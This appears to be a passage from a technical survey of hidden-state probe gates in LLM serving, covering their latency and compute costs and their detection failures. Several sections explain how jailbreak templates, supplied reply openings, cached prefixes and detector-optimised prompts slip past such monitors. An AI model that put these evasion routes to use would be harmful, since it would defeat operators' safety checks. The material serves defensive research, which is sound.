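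The router mainly saved money and seldom raised accuracy. On seven of the nine datasets, its most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single candidate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate model, or within 1.6 points of it, on every dataset, so sending questions elsewhere could improve accuracy only a little. Routing had more room to improve accuracy in NVIDIA's frontier pool because the models there differed more in which questions they could answer.

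Milios and Pal also trained the router on some datasets and tested it on others. On four of seven new datasets, it kept nearly all of its saving or exceeded it, but it saved only 4.0 per cent on Omni-MATH and spent 3.4 per cent more than median pricing on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Success prediction became less accurate even where the savings persisted. On LiveCodeBench, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.67, while the router saved 26.0 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for one trained on LiveCodeBench itself. The length probe therefore accounts for most of the saving that transferred, and an operator who relies on predicted success for a new kind of request will need graded answers to train the success predictor.

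## What the gate costs and saves in time and computation

A gate takes time to run its probe, and it may delay the first token because the system holds that token back until the score is ready. Refusing a request avoids decoding, but rerouting it usually leads to a second prefill.

| Quantity | Requests affected | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's own time | All | Under 1 ms for a linear probe |
| Extra wait for the first token | Those the first model answers | Near zero if the score is ready when prefill ends, otherwise the time to fetch hidden states and run the probe |
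| Decoding saved | Refused requests | (L − 1) × TPOT for the reply the model would have written |
| Second prefill | Rerouted requests | One prefill more than if the system had chosen the fallback at the start |

### Measured probe times

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. The probe's input is the last prompt token's hidden states from all layers, joined into one vector. The table shows how long it took to extract the states and compute the score.

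| Model | Numbers the probe reads | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59,392 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94,720 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 135,168 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 209,920 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 332,800 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 663,552 | 0.69 |

The largest probe has eleven times as many inputs as the smallest but takes less than twice as long to run. It performs roughly 1.3 million arithmetic operations, which a modern GPU finishes in a few microseconds. Most of the measured time is therefore probably fixed overhead, such as moving data and starting GPU operations, so a smaller probe would hardly be faster.

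Sun and colleagues put the overhead at less than 1 per cent, given a typical prefill of 10 to 100 ms and 5 to 50 ms for each generated token. That holds for a long prefill or a whole response, but the 0.38 ms overhead is nearly 4 per cent of a 10 ms prefill. They don't report the hardware, batch size or serving software for these times, so the figures may not carry over to a busy server. The times also exclude prefill, which is reasonable when the model goes on to answer, since it needs the prefill anyway. When the gate refuses or reroutes a request, however, prefill is by far the largest part of the system's work on it. The system also uses the score to write the opening sentence of the model's reply, and the table leaves out the time to process that sentence.

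Meyoyan and Del Corro instead measured whole pipelines, comparing their probes with the common arrangement in which a separate guard model checks the request before the main model starts. Relative to serving without any check, direct pooling added very little time, and the scoring gate only slightly more. The self-attention probe was slower, but more than twice as fast as the pipeline with the smallest guard, which has 780 million parameters. Peak memory was 6.5 to 7.0 GB with the probes and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with the guards. An operator with a spare GPU could run the guard during the main model's prefill, which would hide much of the guard's delay but not reduce its memory use or computation.

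### How many refusals pay for the probe

For a model with a TTFT of 0.2 seconds and a TPOT of 10 ms, decoding a 301-token answer takes 300 × 0.010 = 3 seconds after the first token. A probe that adds 0.69 ms to every request breaks even on time if it prevents one such answer in about 4,300 requests. If the model would have refused anyway, in 80 tokens, each early refusal saves only 0.79 seconds, and the probe has to stop about one request in 1,100 to break even.

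These sums count each request's time separately. The server saves less than this because it decodes many requests together and reads the weights once per step for the whole batch, as Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeStart*.

When Llama-3.1-8B processes eight requests together, each with a 4,096-token prompt, every step reads about 16 GB of weights plus 0.54 GB of cache for each request, or 20.3 GB in total. Removing one request reduces that total by less than 3 per cent, although it removes an eighth of the answers. The server gains most of the benefit only when another request takes the free place, so refusals save little on a server with no queue.

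### Expected time with rerouting

Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues calculated their routing times with a formula that follows from the definition of total response time. In it, s is the small model that runs the gate, l is the large model, and c is the share of requests the gate reroutes. T_s and T_l are the models' total response times when each answers alone.

With a gate, every request spends TTFT_s in the small model's prefill. A share 1 − c continues there and spends (L − 1) × TPOT_s on decoding. The remaining share c goes to the large model, which takes T_l for its own prefill and decoding. The average is

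T_gate = TTFT_s + (1 − c)(L − 1) TPOT_s + c T_l.

An external router chooses a model from the text before either one runs, so each request needs only one prefill:

T_external = (1 − c) T_s + c T_l.

A third design lets the small model write its full answer, checks it and then reroutes the failures:

T_full = T_s + c T_l.

Suppose the small model has a TTFT of 0.2 seconds and a TPOT of 10 ms, and the large model has a TTFT of 0.6 seconds and a TPOT of 30 ms. Let L = 301 and c = 0.3. Then T_s = 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2 seconds and T_l = 0.6 + 9.0 = 9.6 seconds.

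- Gate: 0.2 + 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 9.6 = 5.18 seconds
- External router: 0.7 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 9.6 = 5.12 seconds
- Full answer first: 3.2 + 0.3 × 9.6 = 6.08 seconds

The gate is on average 0.90 seconds faster per request than writing the full answer first, because it avoids 3 seconds of decoding on 30 per cent of requests. It is on average 0.06 seconds slower than the external router, because the small model's prefill is wasted on those requests (c × TTFT_s = 0.3 × 0.2). However, the formula for the external router leaves out the router's own running time, so a router that takes more than 60 ms per request would be slower than the gate.

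The gate can also make up the difference by rerouting fewer requests. If c_g is the gate's share, the two averages are equal when

c_g = c × (T_l − T_s) / (T_l − T_s + TTFT_s) = 0.3 × 6.4 / 6.6 ≈ 0.291.

The gate would have to reroute 291 of every 1,000 requests instead of 300, a reduction of 3 per cent, with the same share of correct answers. On the evidence so far, this should be easy to achieve. At equal reliability, IntroLM sent 30 to 41 per cent fewer requests to the larger model on average than a BERT-style router.

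A net saving is harder to achieve when answers are short or prompts are long. In the second row of the next table, answers are only 11 tokens long. In the third, they remain at 301 tokens, but both models' TTFT is ten times as long. The external router reroutes 30 per cent of requests in each case.

| Case | Gate (s) | External router (s) | Full answer first (s) | Share at which the gate matches the router |
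|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.18 | 5.12 | 6.08 | 29.1% |
| Short answers | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 22.5% |
| Long prefill | 8.60 | 8.00 | 9.50 | 25.0% |

When answers are short, the gate must avoid a quarter of the calls to the large model to break even on time, and it saves only 0.03 seconds compared with writing the full answer first. An operator who mostly serves classification or one-line answers therefore has little reason to use a gate for speed.

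The delay falls unevenly on users, which the averages don't show. In the original example, users whose requests stay on the small model are delayed only by the probe, while those whose requests move to the large model wait 0.8 seconds for the first token instead of 0.6. The system could start both prefills together to avoid this extra wait, but the large model would then start processing every request, and the system would discard most of that work.

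The formula also assumes the same answer length for both models, although the questions that a gate reroutes may need longer answers. If the small model's answers averaged 201 tokens and the large model's about 534, the overall average would still be 301 tokens, but the gate's average time would rise from 5.18 to 6.58 seconds. The external router's average time would rise to 6.52 seconds, so the gap would stay at 0.06 seconds. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing the two designs than for predicting how long users will wait.

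### Why the fallback needs its own prefill

Keys and values depend on the model's weights, so a cache normally works only with the model that filled it. Suppose the first model stores the key (2, 0) for an important word, while the fallback would have computed (0, 2) and has the query (0, 1). The dot product is 2 with the fallback's own key but 0 with the first model's key, so the fallback would give the word much less attention than it should. The caches often differ in shape too, because the models differ in their number of layers, the length of their vectors or how they split text into tokens.

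The benchmark *KVShareArena* (2026) tests what happens when a model reuses a cache from another model or from a prompt with different preceding text. It has 2,150 questions and six pairs of model versions, in which one version reads a cache the other wrote, and it compares 11 methods for repairing or compressing caches. Reusing a cache directly can lower answer quality, even between versions of the same model.

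Some systems avoid the restriction. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes an earlier system, DroidSpeak, that reuses caches between models fine-tuned from the same base. *Cache-to-Cache*'s own method works across model families and sizes, but it is meant to pass information from one model to another, not to save computation. Activated LoRA avoids the restriction by leaving the base model's cache valid.

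The possible gain from transferring a cache depends on the length of the prompt. If the large model could take over the small model's cache perfectly and with no added time, it would skip prefill on 30 per cent of requests. That would save 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 seconds in the original example, or 3.5 per cent of the average response time. In the long-prefill case it would save 1.8 of 8.6 seconds, or 21 per cent. The saving with short prompts is too small to justify risking worse answers.

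### Stopping prefill at a middle layer

If a probe reads layer 22 of a 36-layer model, the score can be ready before the model runs the last 14 layers. The system can then skip those layers, which saves about 39 per cent (14/36) of the prefill computation for that request, because each layer needs nearly the same amount of computation.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, apply this idea to TACIT, a separate guard that classifies the record of an AI agent's messages and tool calls as safe or unsafe. It runs a classifier on the hidden states of an unmodified language model, such as Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, a single-layer probe did best at layer 22, with a validation macro-F1 of 80.9 per cent, compared with 79.0 at the final layer. A classifier that combines layers scored 85.3 per cent with the first 22 layers and 86.2 with all 36.

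Because TACIT never generates an answer, its operator can delete layers 23 to 36 and save 39 per cent of the computation on every record. Jiao and Anderson calculated this saving from the number of layers and did not time a shortened model. They measured TACIT's latency at 40 ms, compared with 53 ms for a guard that generates a two-token verdict and 215 ms for one that generates about 13 tokens. Most of TACIT's 40 ms is its forward pass, since the classifier takes less than a millisecond. A gate in the serving model needs no extra forward pass for requests the model answers, because the model already runs that pass to answer them.

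A serving model can't drop its upper layers, because it needs them to write answers. It saves computation only on the requests it stops. If the gate stops 1 per cent of requests at layer 22, the saving is

0.01 × 14/36 ≈ 0.0039,

or about 0.4 per cent of all prefill computation. For a million requests with prompts of equal length, the model would skip 140,000 of 36 million layer passes. Even if the gate rerouted 30 per cent of requests, it would save only 11.7 per cent of the small model's prefill. In the earlier routing example, that is about 0.02 seconds of the 5.18-second average.

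Skipping the upper layers to save time also makes the gate less accurate when those layers contain useful information. Sun and colleagues found that a probe on the middle layer alone had an AUROC 0.024 to 0.059 lower than a probe on all layers across the six models, for example 0.920 instead of 0.957 on Qwen3-14B. A slightly less accurate gate could easily waste more time on wrong decisions than it saves in prefill.

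A more useful effect of reading a middle layer is that the probe can run while the model computes the remaining layers. If prefill takes 200 ms, the last 14 layers take about 78 ms, far longer than any probe time Sun and colleagues measured. The score would then be ready before the first token, and the gate would add almost no wait.

### Getting hidden states out of serving software

Whether a gate runs nearly as fast as the measured probes depends on how easily it can access the hidden states. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which presents a plug-in for vLLM, reports that the standard vLLM package gives no access to important internal states.

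Developers often read hidden states by attaching a Python function to a layer. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) reports that such functions make the GPU wait for the CPU and force the software off its fast path, in which it replays a prepared sequence of GPU operations. The paper's library, DMI-Lib, copies the states into a GPU buffer and sends them to the CPU in the background. It slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent and online serving under moderate traffic by 6 per cent on average.

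An overhead of 6 per cent would change the earlier sums. On a 3.2-second response it is 0.19 seconds, and the gate would have to prevent a full answer to 6.4 per cent of requests to recover it. DMI-Lib is a general tool for exporting many kinds of internal data, however, and a gate needs much less. For a 4,096-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, the amounts are:

| Hidden states copied | Data | Time at 25 GB per second |
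|---|---|---|
| Last token, one layer | 8 KiB | Under 0.001 ms |
| Last token, all 32 layers | 256 KiB | 0.01 ms |
| All tokens, all 32 layers | 1 GiB | 43 ms |

A final-token probe can run almost anywhere, but a probe on all tokens should run on the GPU and send out only its score. Background copying works less well for a gate than for logging, because the gate needs the score before the system releases the first token.

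In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran their probes inside vLLM. Each probe is a short logical rule, such as "feature A or feature B, but not feature C". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The software computes only the features that the rules use. With 1,000 probes running at once, vLLM kept 97 to 98 per cent of its throughput and 99.8 per cent of its cache memory. The rules averaged 80.5 per cent accuracy over 24 tasks, about one point below probes that use all 16,000 features of one layer. The throughput result is good evidence that many probes can share a server. However, throughput measures the work a server completes per second, not how much longer a single user waits.

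### Batches

Serving software often runs several prompts through prefill together, which limits how much time a gate can save by stopping one of them. *FlowPrefill* (Hsieh, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a single prompt of 32 to 256 tokens couldn't keep a GPU fully busy. Adding more short prompts to the batch raised throughput quickly and latency only modestly. Removing one of them at layer 22 would therefore save little time, because the GPU still has to run the other 14 layers for the rest. Long prompts fill the GPU on their own, so stopping one saves time roughly in proportion to the work skipped.

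The serving software must also be able to stop partway through a forward pass. FlowPrefill (Hsieh et al.) modifies vLLM to check for an interruption between the main operations of each layer, and a more urgent request then waited less than 4.5 ms before it could start. FlowPrefill pauses the whole batch and resumes it later, whereas a gate would have to remove one request and let the others continue. When a model is split across several GPUs, they all have to stop at the same point, or some will wait indefinitely for data from the others.

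Other ways of speeding up prefill can alter the hidden states that a probe reads. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks (experts), and operators can use fewer to save time. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues kept about two thirds of the selected experts in Qwen1.5-MoE. Under one jailbreak, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 46.6 to 65.0 per cent. Using all the selected experts for the prompt and the first output token removed nearly all the increase. They did not test probes, but the result suggests that prefill with fewer experts changes how the model responds to harmful requests. An operator who turns on such a setting should measure the gate's errors again.

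### Prompts in chunks

Processing a prompt in chunks removes most of the benefit of stopping at a middle layer. Each chunk passes through all the layers before the next one starts, and a final-token probe gets its input only from the last chunk. With a 4,096-token prompt in eight equal chunks, seven have already passed through all 36 layers when the last one reaches layer 22. Stopping there skips

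1/8 × 14/36 ≈ 4.9 per cent

of the prefill, not 39 per cent. The exact figure is slightly higher, because tokens in the last chunk attend to more text. If the gate stops 1 per cent of requests, the saving falls from 0.4 to about 0.05 per cent of all prefill computation.

The gate can save more when chunks are larger. With two chunks of 2,048 tokens, the saving is 19 per cent. Hsieh and colleagues found that larger chunks use the GPU more efficiently but make other requests wait longer, so an operator is unlikely to choose the chunk size based on how much the gate saves.

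A gate could instead score the last token of every chunk and stop as soon as one score is high. This would skip the remaining chunks when the harmful text comes early. But a chunk may end after "How do I kill" and before "a Python process", so the gate needs a higher threshold for stopping before the last chunk.

Probes that combine all tokens have to keep a running result between chunks. Spanioli and David's rules take as input whether a feature was active at the last token, at any token, or at two or more tokens. The software can update each of these inputs as tokens arrive, without storing the earlier hidden states. A probe that averages hidden states can likewise keep a running sum and a token count.

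### Separate machines for prefill and decoding

When prefill and decoding run on separate machines, a refusal reduces work only on the decoding machines. If a gate refuses 10 per cent of requests, the decoding machines do about 10 per cent less work, assuming answers of similar length, while the prefill machines do as much as before. The gate therefore doesn't let a service accept more requests if its prefill machines are already full. Rerouting adds to their work if both models use the same prefill machines, since each rerouted request occupies them twice.

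The balance between the gate's costs and savings depends on the application. In the production traffic that Hsieh and colleagues used, chat prompts averaged 590 tokens and web-search prompts 5,976. They note that one long prompt can occupy a GPU for hundreds of milliseconds and delay the prompts behind it. A text classifier in front of the model can shorten that queue, but a gate after prefill cannot.

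A gate on the prefill side avoids sending the cache, which would take about 21 ms at 25 GB per second for a 4,096-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. The gate saves all of that time only if it finishes before the transfer starts. If the system sends each layer's keys and values as soon as they are ready, it will have sent much of the cache by the time a final-layer probe produces its score.

### Reused prefixes

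Reusing a stored prefix shortens prefill, so the gate wastes less computation when it refuses or reroutes a request. The large model can also shorten its prefill if it has its own cache of the same standing instructions.

However, because the hidden states of the reused tokens are missing, a probe that pools all tokens can give the same prompt two different scores. Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens, and a linear probe averages its logits over them. The first 3,600 tokens are a document with an average logit of 2.0, and the last 400 are a question with an average of −1.0. When the prompt first arrives, the score is

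0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 1.7.

If the document is already in the cache on the next request, the probe is applied only to the question and the score is −1.0. A gate with a threshold of 0 would flag the first request and pass the second. A user could get past such a gate by resending a refused request while the document was still in the cache.

A final-token probe doesn't have this problem, even if the whole prompt is in the cache, because the model generally has to process the last token again to get the probabilities for the first output token. A pooled linear probe can avoid the problem if the system stores one extra number with each cached block, the sum of the probe's logits for the tokens in that block. In the example, the probe would add 3,600 × 2.0 = 7,200 from the cache to 400 × (−1.0) = −400 from the question and divide by 4,000, which gives 1.7 again.

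Rules like those in GateWatch would also need stored results, since 61 per cent of the features they use depend on more than the last token. These results are valid only for the probe that produced them, so after a probe update the system must reprocess the cached text or wait until new requests have replaced it.

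## Harmful requests that the gate misses

A gate doesn't stop a harmful request that scores below its threshold. In SafeSwitch, such a request never triggers the refusal head, so the model answers as if it had no gate. A second-stage classifier can't correct the miss, because it never receives the request. Some misses come from how the probe scores the prompt, and a better probe could avoid them. Others are unavoidable, because the harm doesn't exist until the model writes its answer.

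### Requests inside jailbreak templates

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, measured how often final-token probes miss jailbreaks. The probes follow SafeSwitch's design and were trained on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, but no jailbreaks. Doda tested them on new harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other misleading text. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

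| Test prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

The templates account for the drop, since the requests inside them are the same. The probes generally handled new requests well, flagging 96 to 100 per cent of the plain ones from two other collections. They missed 250 of the 900 jailbreak prompts on Llama, 118 on Mistral and 328 on OLMo3.

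A lower threshold would catch more of these jailbreaks, but the OLMo3 probe already flags more than a third of the harmless XSTest prompts. XSTest is deliberately difficult, so an operator should expect a much lower rate on ordinary traffic.

### Why a wider probe does not solve the problem

Each probe condenses the hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it. If 64 numbers were too few to hold the relevant information, a wider probe would do better. Doda increased the width in steps to 1,024. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2 to 78.0 per cent on Llama and from 86.9 to 87.6 per cent on Mistral, but fell from 63.6 to 55.7 per cent on OLMo3. The changes also weren't steady, as the Mistral probe did best at a width of 512, where it detected 91.9 per cent.

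The probe's weights help explain why the gate misses some harmful requests. The first step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with 64 rows, and any part of the state at right angles to all the rows has no effect on the score. For example, if a hidden state has three numbers and the matrix has the single row (1, 0, 0), the states (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, 0) get the same score, even if the second number is important.

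The probe picks up little of what distinguishes a missed jailbreak from a harmless prompt. Doda calculated the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts, then measured how much of its squared length lies in the directions that affect the score. The share was 3.5 per cent on Llama, 2.4 on Mistral and 3.2 on OLMo3. For the difference between plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, it was 9.0, 12.3 and 12.6 per cent. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the size of Llama's hidden states, 64 random directions would capture 64/4,096 ≈ 1.6 per cent on average.

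A wider matrix can use more directions, but the training examples contain no jailbreaks, so the loss never rewards weights that would detect them. Doda also found that, in the directions the probe uses, the jailbreaks it caught differed from those it missed in much the same way as plain harmful requests differ from harmless prompts. The probe seems to catch a jailbreak when the jailbreak's last hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful request. Adding jailbreaks to the training data is an obvious remedy, but Doda did not test it.

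### Scores at earlier tokens

Doda next applied the same probes to every token of the prompt. Doda could locate the original request word for word inside the template in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe's score exceeded the threshold somewhere in the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request was about 0.998, compared with about 0.17 at the last token.

Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak on all three models, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. One stray high score is enough to flag a prompt, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce one. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, a 50-token prompt would be flagged 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent of the time. The probes were also trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. Kramár and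 colleagues average scores over windows of tokens, which reduces the influence of any single token.

The failure of the maximum score also weakens the evidence from the 279 located requests. Doda says that a missed jailbreak scores high at the request, and that the score drops sharply by the last token. But harmless XSTest prompts on Llama show the same pattern, with an average maximum score of 0.998 and an average final score of 0.229. A high score at the request therefore does not by itself show that the probe detected harm there.

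### The trajectory model

Better evidence that earlier tokens hold useful information comes from a model of the whole sequence of hidden states. Doda built it in four steps:

1. Compress each token's hidden state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis.
2. Fit one hidden Markov model to harmful training prompts and another to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that moves between a few unobserved states (two in this case), each of which produces vectors scattered around its own average.
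3. For a new prompt, compute the log-probability of the user's tokens under each model, subtract the harmless value from the harmful one and divide by the number of tokens.
4. Flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold chosen on the training data.

For example, if a 100-token prompt has a log-probability of −9,000 under the harmful model and −9,050 under the harmless one, its score is 50/100 = 0.5. Unlike the maximum, this score depends on all the tokens and their order.

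| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the final-token probe missed | 250 | 118 | 328 |
| Missed jailbreaks that the trajectory model flagged | 236 | 106 | 310 |
| All jailbreaks flagged (%) | 98.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| XSTest prompts flagged (%) | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

The trajectory model caught 90 to 95 per cent of the misses and flagged fewer than half as many XSTest prompts as the final-token probes. Its training data contained no jailbreaks, so it did not memorise the templates.

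Doda nevertheless calls it a diagnostic, not a deployed defence. Caution is reasonable because the tests included no harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates. These templates are usually much longer than XSTest's questions, and within most of the test sets the score rose somewhat with length. The model may therefore be reacting partly to long or unusual prompts. Wrapping harmless requests in the same templates would show how much of the result depends on the request itself.

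Like other detectors that read every token, the trajectory model would also miss any text loaded from a cache.

### Recognition without refusal

A jailbreak could succeed because the model's hidden states no longer distinguish the request from a harmless one, or because the model complies even though they do. A gate can help only in the second case, which Liu, He and colleagues call a gap between recognition and enforcement in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at each layer of several open models, then compared its output with whether the model refused.

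Jailbreak wrappers reduced refusals by 41 per cent but lowered the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6 per cent. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 plain harmful requests and a probe detects 95. If the 41 and 6 per cent are relative reductions, the model would refuse about 53 of the same requests when wrapped, and the probe would detect about 89. The gate would then stop at least 36 requests that the model would have answered.

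Liu and colleagues also found that no single layer was reliable. On Qwen3-4B, probes on the early layers detected most harmful requests that followed a fictional introduction, while probes on the final layers missed most of them. In other models, text added after the request mainly disrupted the middle layers. Their detector, Sentinel, therefore combines five to eight layers that tend to fail on different attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, Sentinel flagged 91.1 per cent of a collection of jailbreaks, while HiddenDetect flagged 66.7 per cent, perhaps because it relies on signs of refusal, which jailbreaks suppress.

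These results agree with Doda's. In both studies, the prompt's hidden states still contained information about a harmful request after a jailbreak had disguised it, but not necessarily at the layer and token that a given probe reads. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. The studies support using probes that combine several layers or tokens rather than probes that depend on one hidden state.

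The size of the gap is less certain. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 1,000 sexual image descriptions and 1,000 harmless descriptions of home scenes, which is a narrow basis for a general harm detector. The 91.1 per cent is a detection rate on attacks alone and doesn't measure false positives. On Labelled, a varied collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, Sentinel's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also caution that even if a probe can separate two classes, this doesn't show that the model understands the intent or uses that information when it answers.

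### Harm that first appears in the answer

Even a perfect probe can use only the prompt. When answers are sampled, the same prompt can produce both safe and harmful answers, and the gate can't predict which kind will be generated.

Suppose users ask 1,000 similar questions about a medicine, and the model gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of its answers. A gate that passes every question lets through 20 harmful answers, while one that refuses every question turns away 980 users who would have received a safe answer. No threshold can separate the two groups. A check on the answers could in principle stop the 20 harmful ones and let the other 980 through.

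Longer answers have more places where harmful content can appear. If each paragraph has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of containing something harmful, the chance is 1 per cent for a two-paragraph answer and 18 per cent for a forty-paragraph answer.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used prompt-side probes to identify, with high precision, when a model would refuse, fall for a jailbreak or ignore the requested format. However, behaviour over longer outputs was harder to predict, and tasks that required knowledge from outside the model were particularly difficult.

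In other cases, harmful text reaches the model after the gate has run. An assistant that searches the web may retrieve, partway through its answer, a page that contains hidden instructions. The gate can't detect these instructions from the original request, but the system can run it again on each new document, because the model has to process that text before it continues.

### Supplied reply openings

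Some services let the caller write the start of the assistant's reply. Callers can use this to set the format of an answer, but attackers also use it to jailbreak models.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reported that defences acting on the prompt often fail against such openings, but in a note to the second version, its author, Subhadip Mitra, says that errors in the evaluation code leave this finding unsupported. The paper also proposed a response-time probe, which classifies the hidden states of the first few generated tokens and stops the answer if they indicate compliance with a harmful request. Mitra says the errors leave the probe's results unsupported too.

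According to the note, a theoretical argument in the paper doesn't depend on the faulty experiments. The argument concerns defences that intervene only if the hidden state at one layer lies outside a region typical of harmless requests. Such a defence can't detect an attack whose hidden state falls inside that region. This is correct but nearly true by definition, and it doesn't establish how easily an attacker can produce such a state or whether a supplied opening does so.

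A prefilled opening to the model's reply comes after the request, so the causal mask prevents it from changing the hidden states of the request or of the template tokens before the reply. A gate that reads one of those tokens gives the same score with or without the opening. The opening affects only a gate that reads the last token of the whole input, because that token now belongs to the reply, a position the gate's training may never have covered. An operator can avoid this by having the gate always read the token at the end of the user's turn.

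A probe that predicts compliance has to read a token that comes after the opening, because the opening can change whether the model complies.

A probe that reads hidden states during the response could use more information than a gate, but it would add a short delay. If it averages the hidden states of the first five generated tokens, the system has to hold those tokens back for about five decoding steps. At 10 ms per output token, every user would wait about 50 ms longer for the first visible text, whereas a linear probe on the prompt would add less than 1 ms.

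### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another. A diffusion language model instead starts with an answer made entirely of placeholders, called mask tokens, and replaces them with words over several steps. Its attention runs in both directions, and every position in the answer has a hidden state from the first step, so a detector can read something about the coming answer before the model has chosen any of its words.

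Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, use these states in a detector called ReFuse. One linear classifier averages the final-layer hidden states of the prompt, and another averages those of the masked answer. If their harmfulness scores are p_P and p_R, the combined score is

s = λ × p_P + (1 − λ) × p_R,

where λ sets the weight of the prompt. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. A jailbreak that scores 0.2 on the prompt and 0.9 on the masked answer gets 0.55, so ReFuse rejects it although the prompt alone looks safe.

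They trained both classifiers on 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones, then tested them on nine sets of harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks. The table shows the results for LLaDA-8B in per cent. The first three columns give the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that pass the detector and get a harmful answer. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the whole system refused.

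| Detector | Average of nine sets | Attack using mask tokens | Automatically rewritten requests | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29 | 97.14 | 100.00 | 12.22 |
| Prompt classifier only | 11.27 | 63.43 | 1.67 | 12.22 |
| Answer classifier only | 11.58 | 6.29 | 30.00 | 20.00 |
| Reject if either classifier flags | 3.74 | 6.29 | 1.67 | 20.00 |
| ReFuse | 3.31 | 8.57 | 0.56 | 15.56 |

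The two classifiers perform about equally well on average, but combining them works well because they fail on different attacks. Adding their scores caused fewer wrongful refusals than rejecting every prompt that either classifier flagged.

Most of ReFuse's gain over the prompt classifier comes from one attack, which places mask tokens in the prompt and works only on diffusion models. Without that attack, the average success rate is 4.8 per cent with the prompt classifier and 2.7 per cent with ReFuse. The improvement is still worthwhile, but it's much smaller than when the attack is included, where the averages are 11.27 and 3.31 per cent.

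The nine sets include supplied reply openings. On these, the prompt classifier reduced the attack success rate from 11.67 to 0.56 per cent, so a prompt-side check doesn't always fail against them. This result comes from one diffusion model and may not carry over to autoregressive models.

ReFuse was less effective on another model, Dream-7B. It reduced the average attack success rate from 44.27 to 13.23 per cent, but one attack that nests the request inside a harmless-looking task still succeeded 87 per cent of the time. Tests that use fixed attacks also overstate how well hidden-state detectors work, because both Liu and colleagues and Hazimeh and colleagues found that attackers evade a detector more often when they optimise their prompts against it.

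ReFuse requires an extra pass over the prompt. A version that gets both scores from a single pass had an average attack success rate of 4.17 per cent, but it refused 4.63 per cent of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, compared with 0.74 per cent for standard ReFuse.

An autoregressive model has nothing equivalent to the masked answer. When prefill ends, it has hidden states for the prompt's tokens and probabilities for the next token. A hidden state for the tenth word of the answer can't exist until the model has chosen and processed the first nine. A developer could append placeholder tokens to the prompt, but an ordinary model hasn't learned to represent a future answer there. The nearest equivalent is a trained test token such as IntroLM's, which gathers information from the prompt but does not draft an answer.

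### Monitoring during decoding

As an autoregressive model writes its answer, a monitor can score the hidden states of each new token. Liu, Liu and colleagues report in *TrajGuard* that these states carry stronger and steadier signs of risk than the jailbreak prompt does. The monitor can therefore complement a gate by catching harm that the gate missed or that first appears in the answer.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for harm that is implicit, such as bad advice in a friendly tone. It computes three linear scores from the hidden state of the current token:

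- f rises when harmful text is likely to begin soon.
- c rises when the answer looks safe or supportive.
- r rises when the answer is drifting from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies.

The raw score is g = f − αc + βr, where α and β are fixed weights. The monitor smooths it over time:

mₜ = 0.3 × gₜ + 0.7 × mₜ₋₁.

If m starts at 0 and g is 1 for three tokens in a row, m rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor stops the answer at the third token. If g is 1 for only the first token and 0 after that, m reaches only 0.30 and then falls.

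The three scores use just 387 trained parameters. On Qwen3-8B, AERIC increased average response time by 2.34 per cent, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate guard model that checks each new token, increased it by 79.40 per cent. These increases would add about 0.07 and 2.5 seconds, respectively, to the 3.2-second response in the earlier example. The measurements used 63 prompts and answers of at most 64 tokens on one GPU, so the overhead on a busy server could differ.

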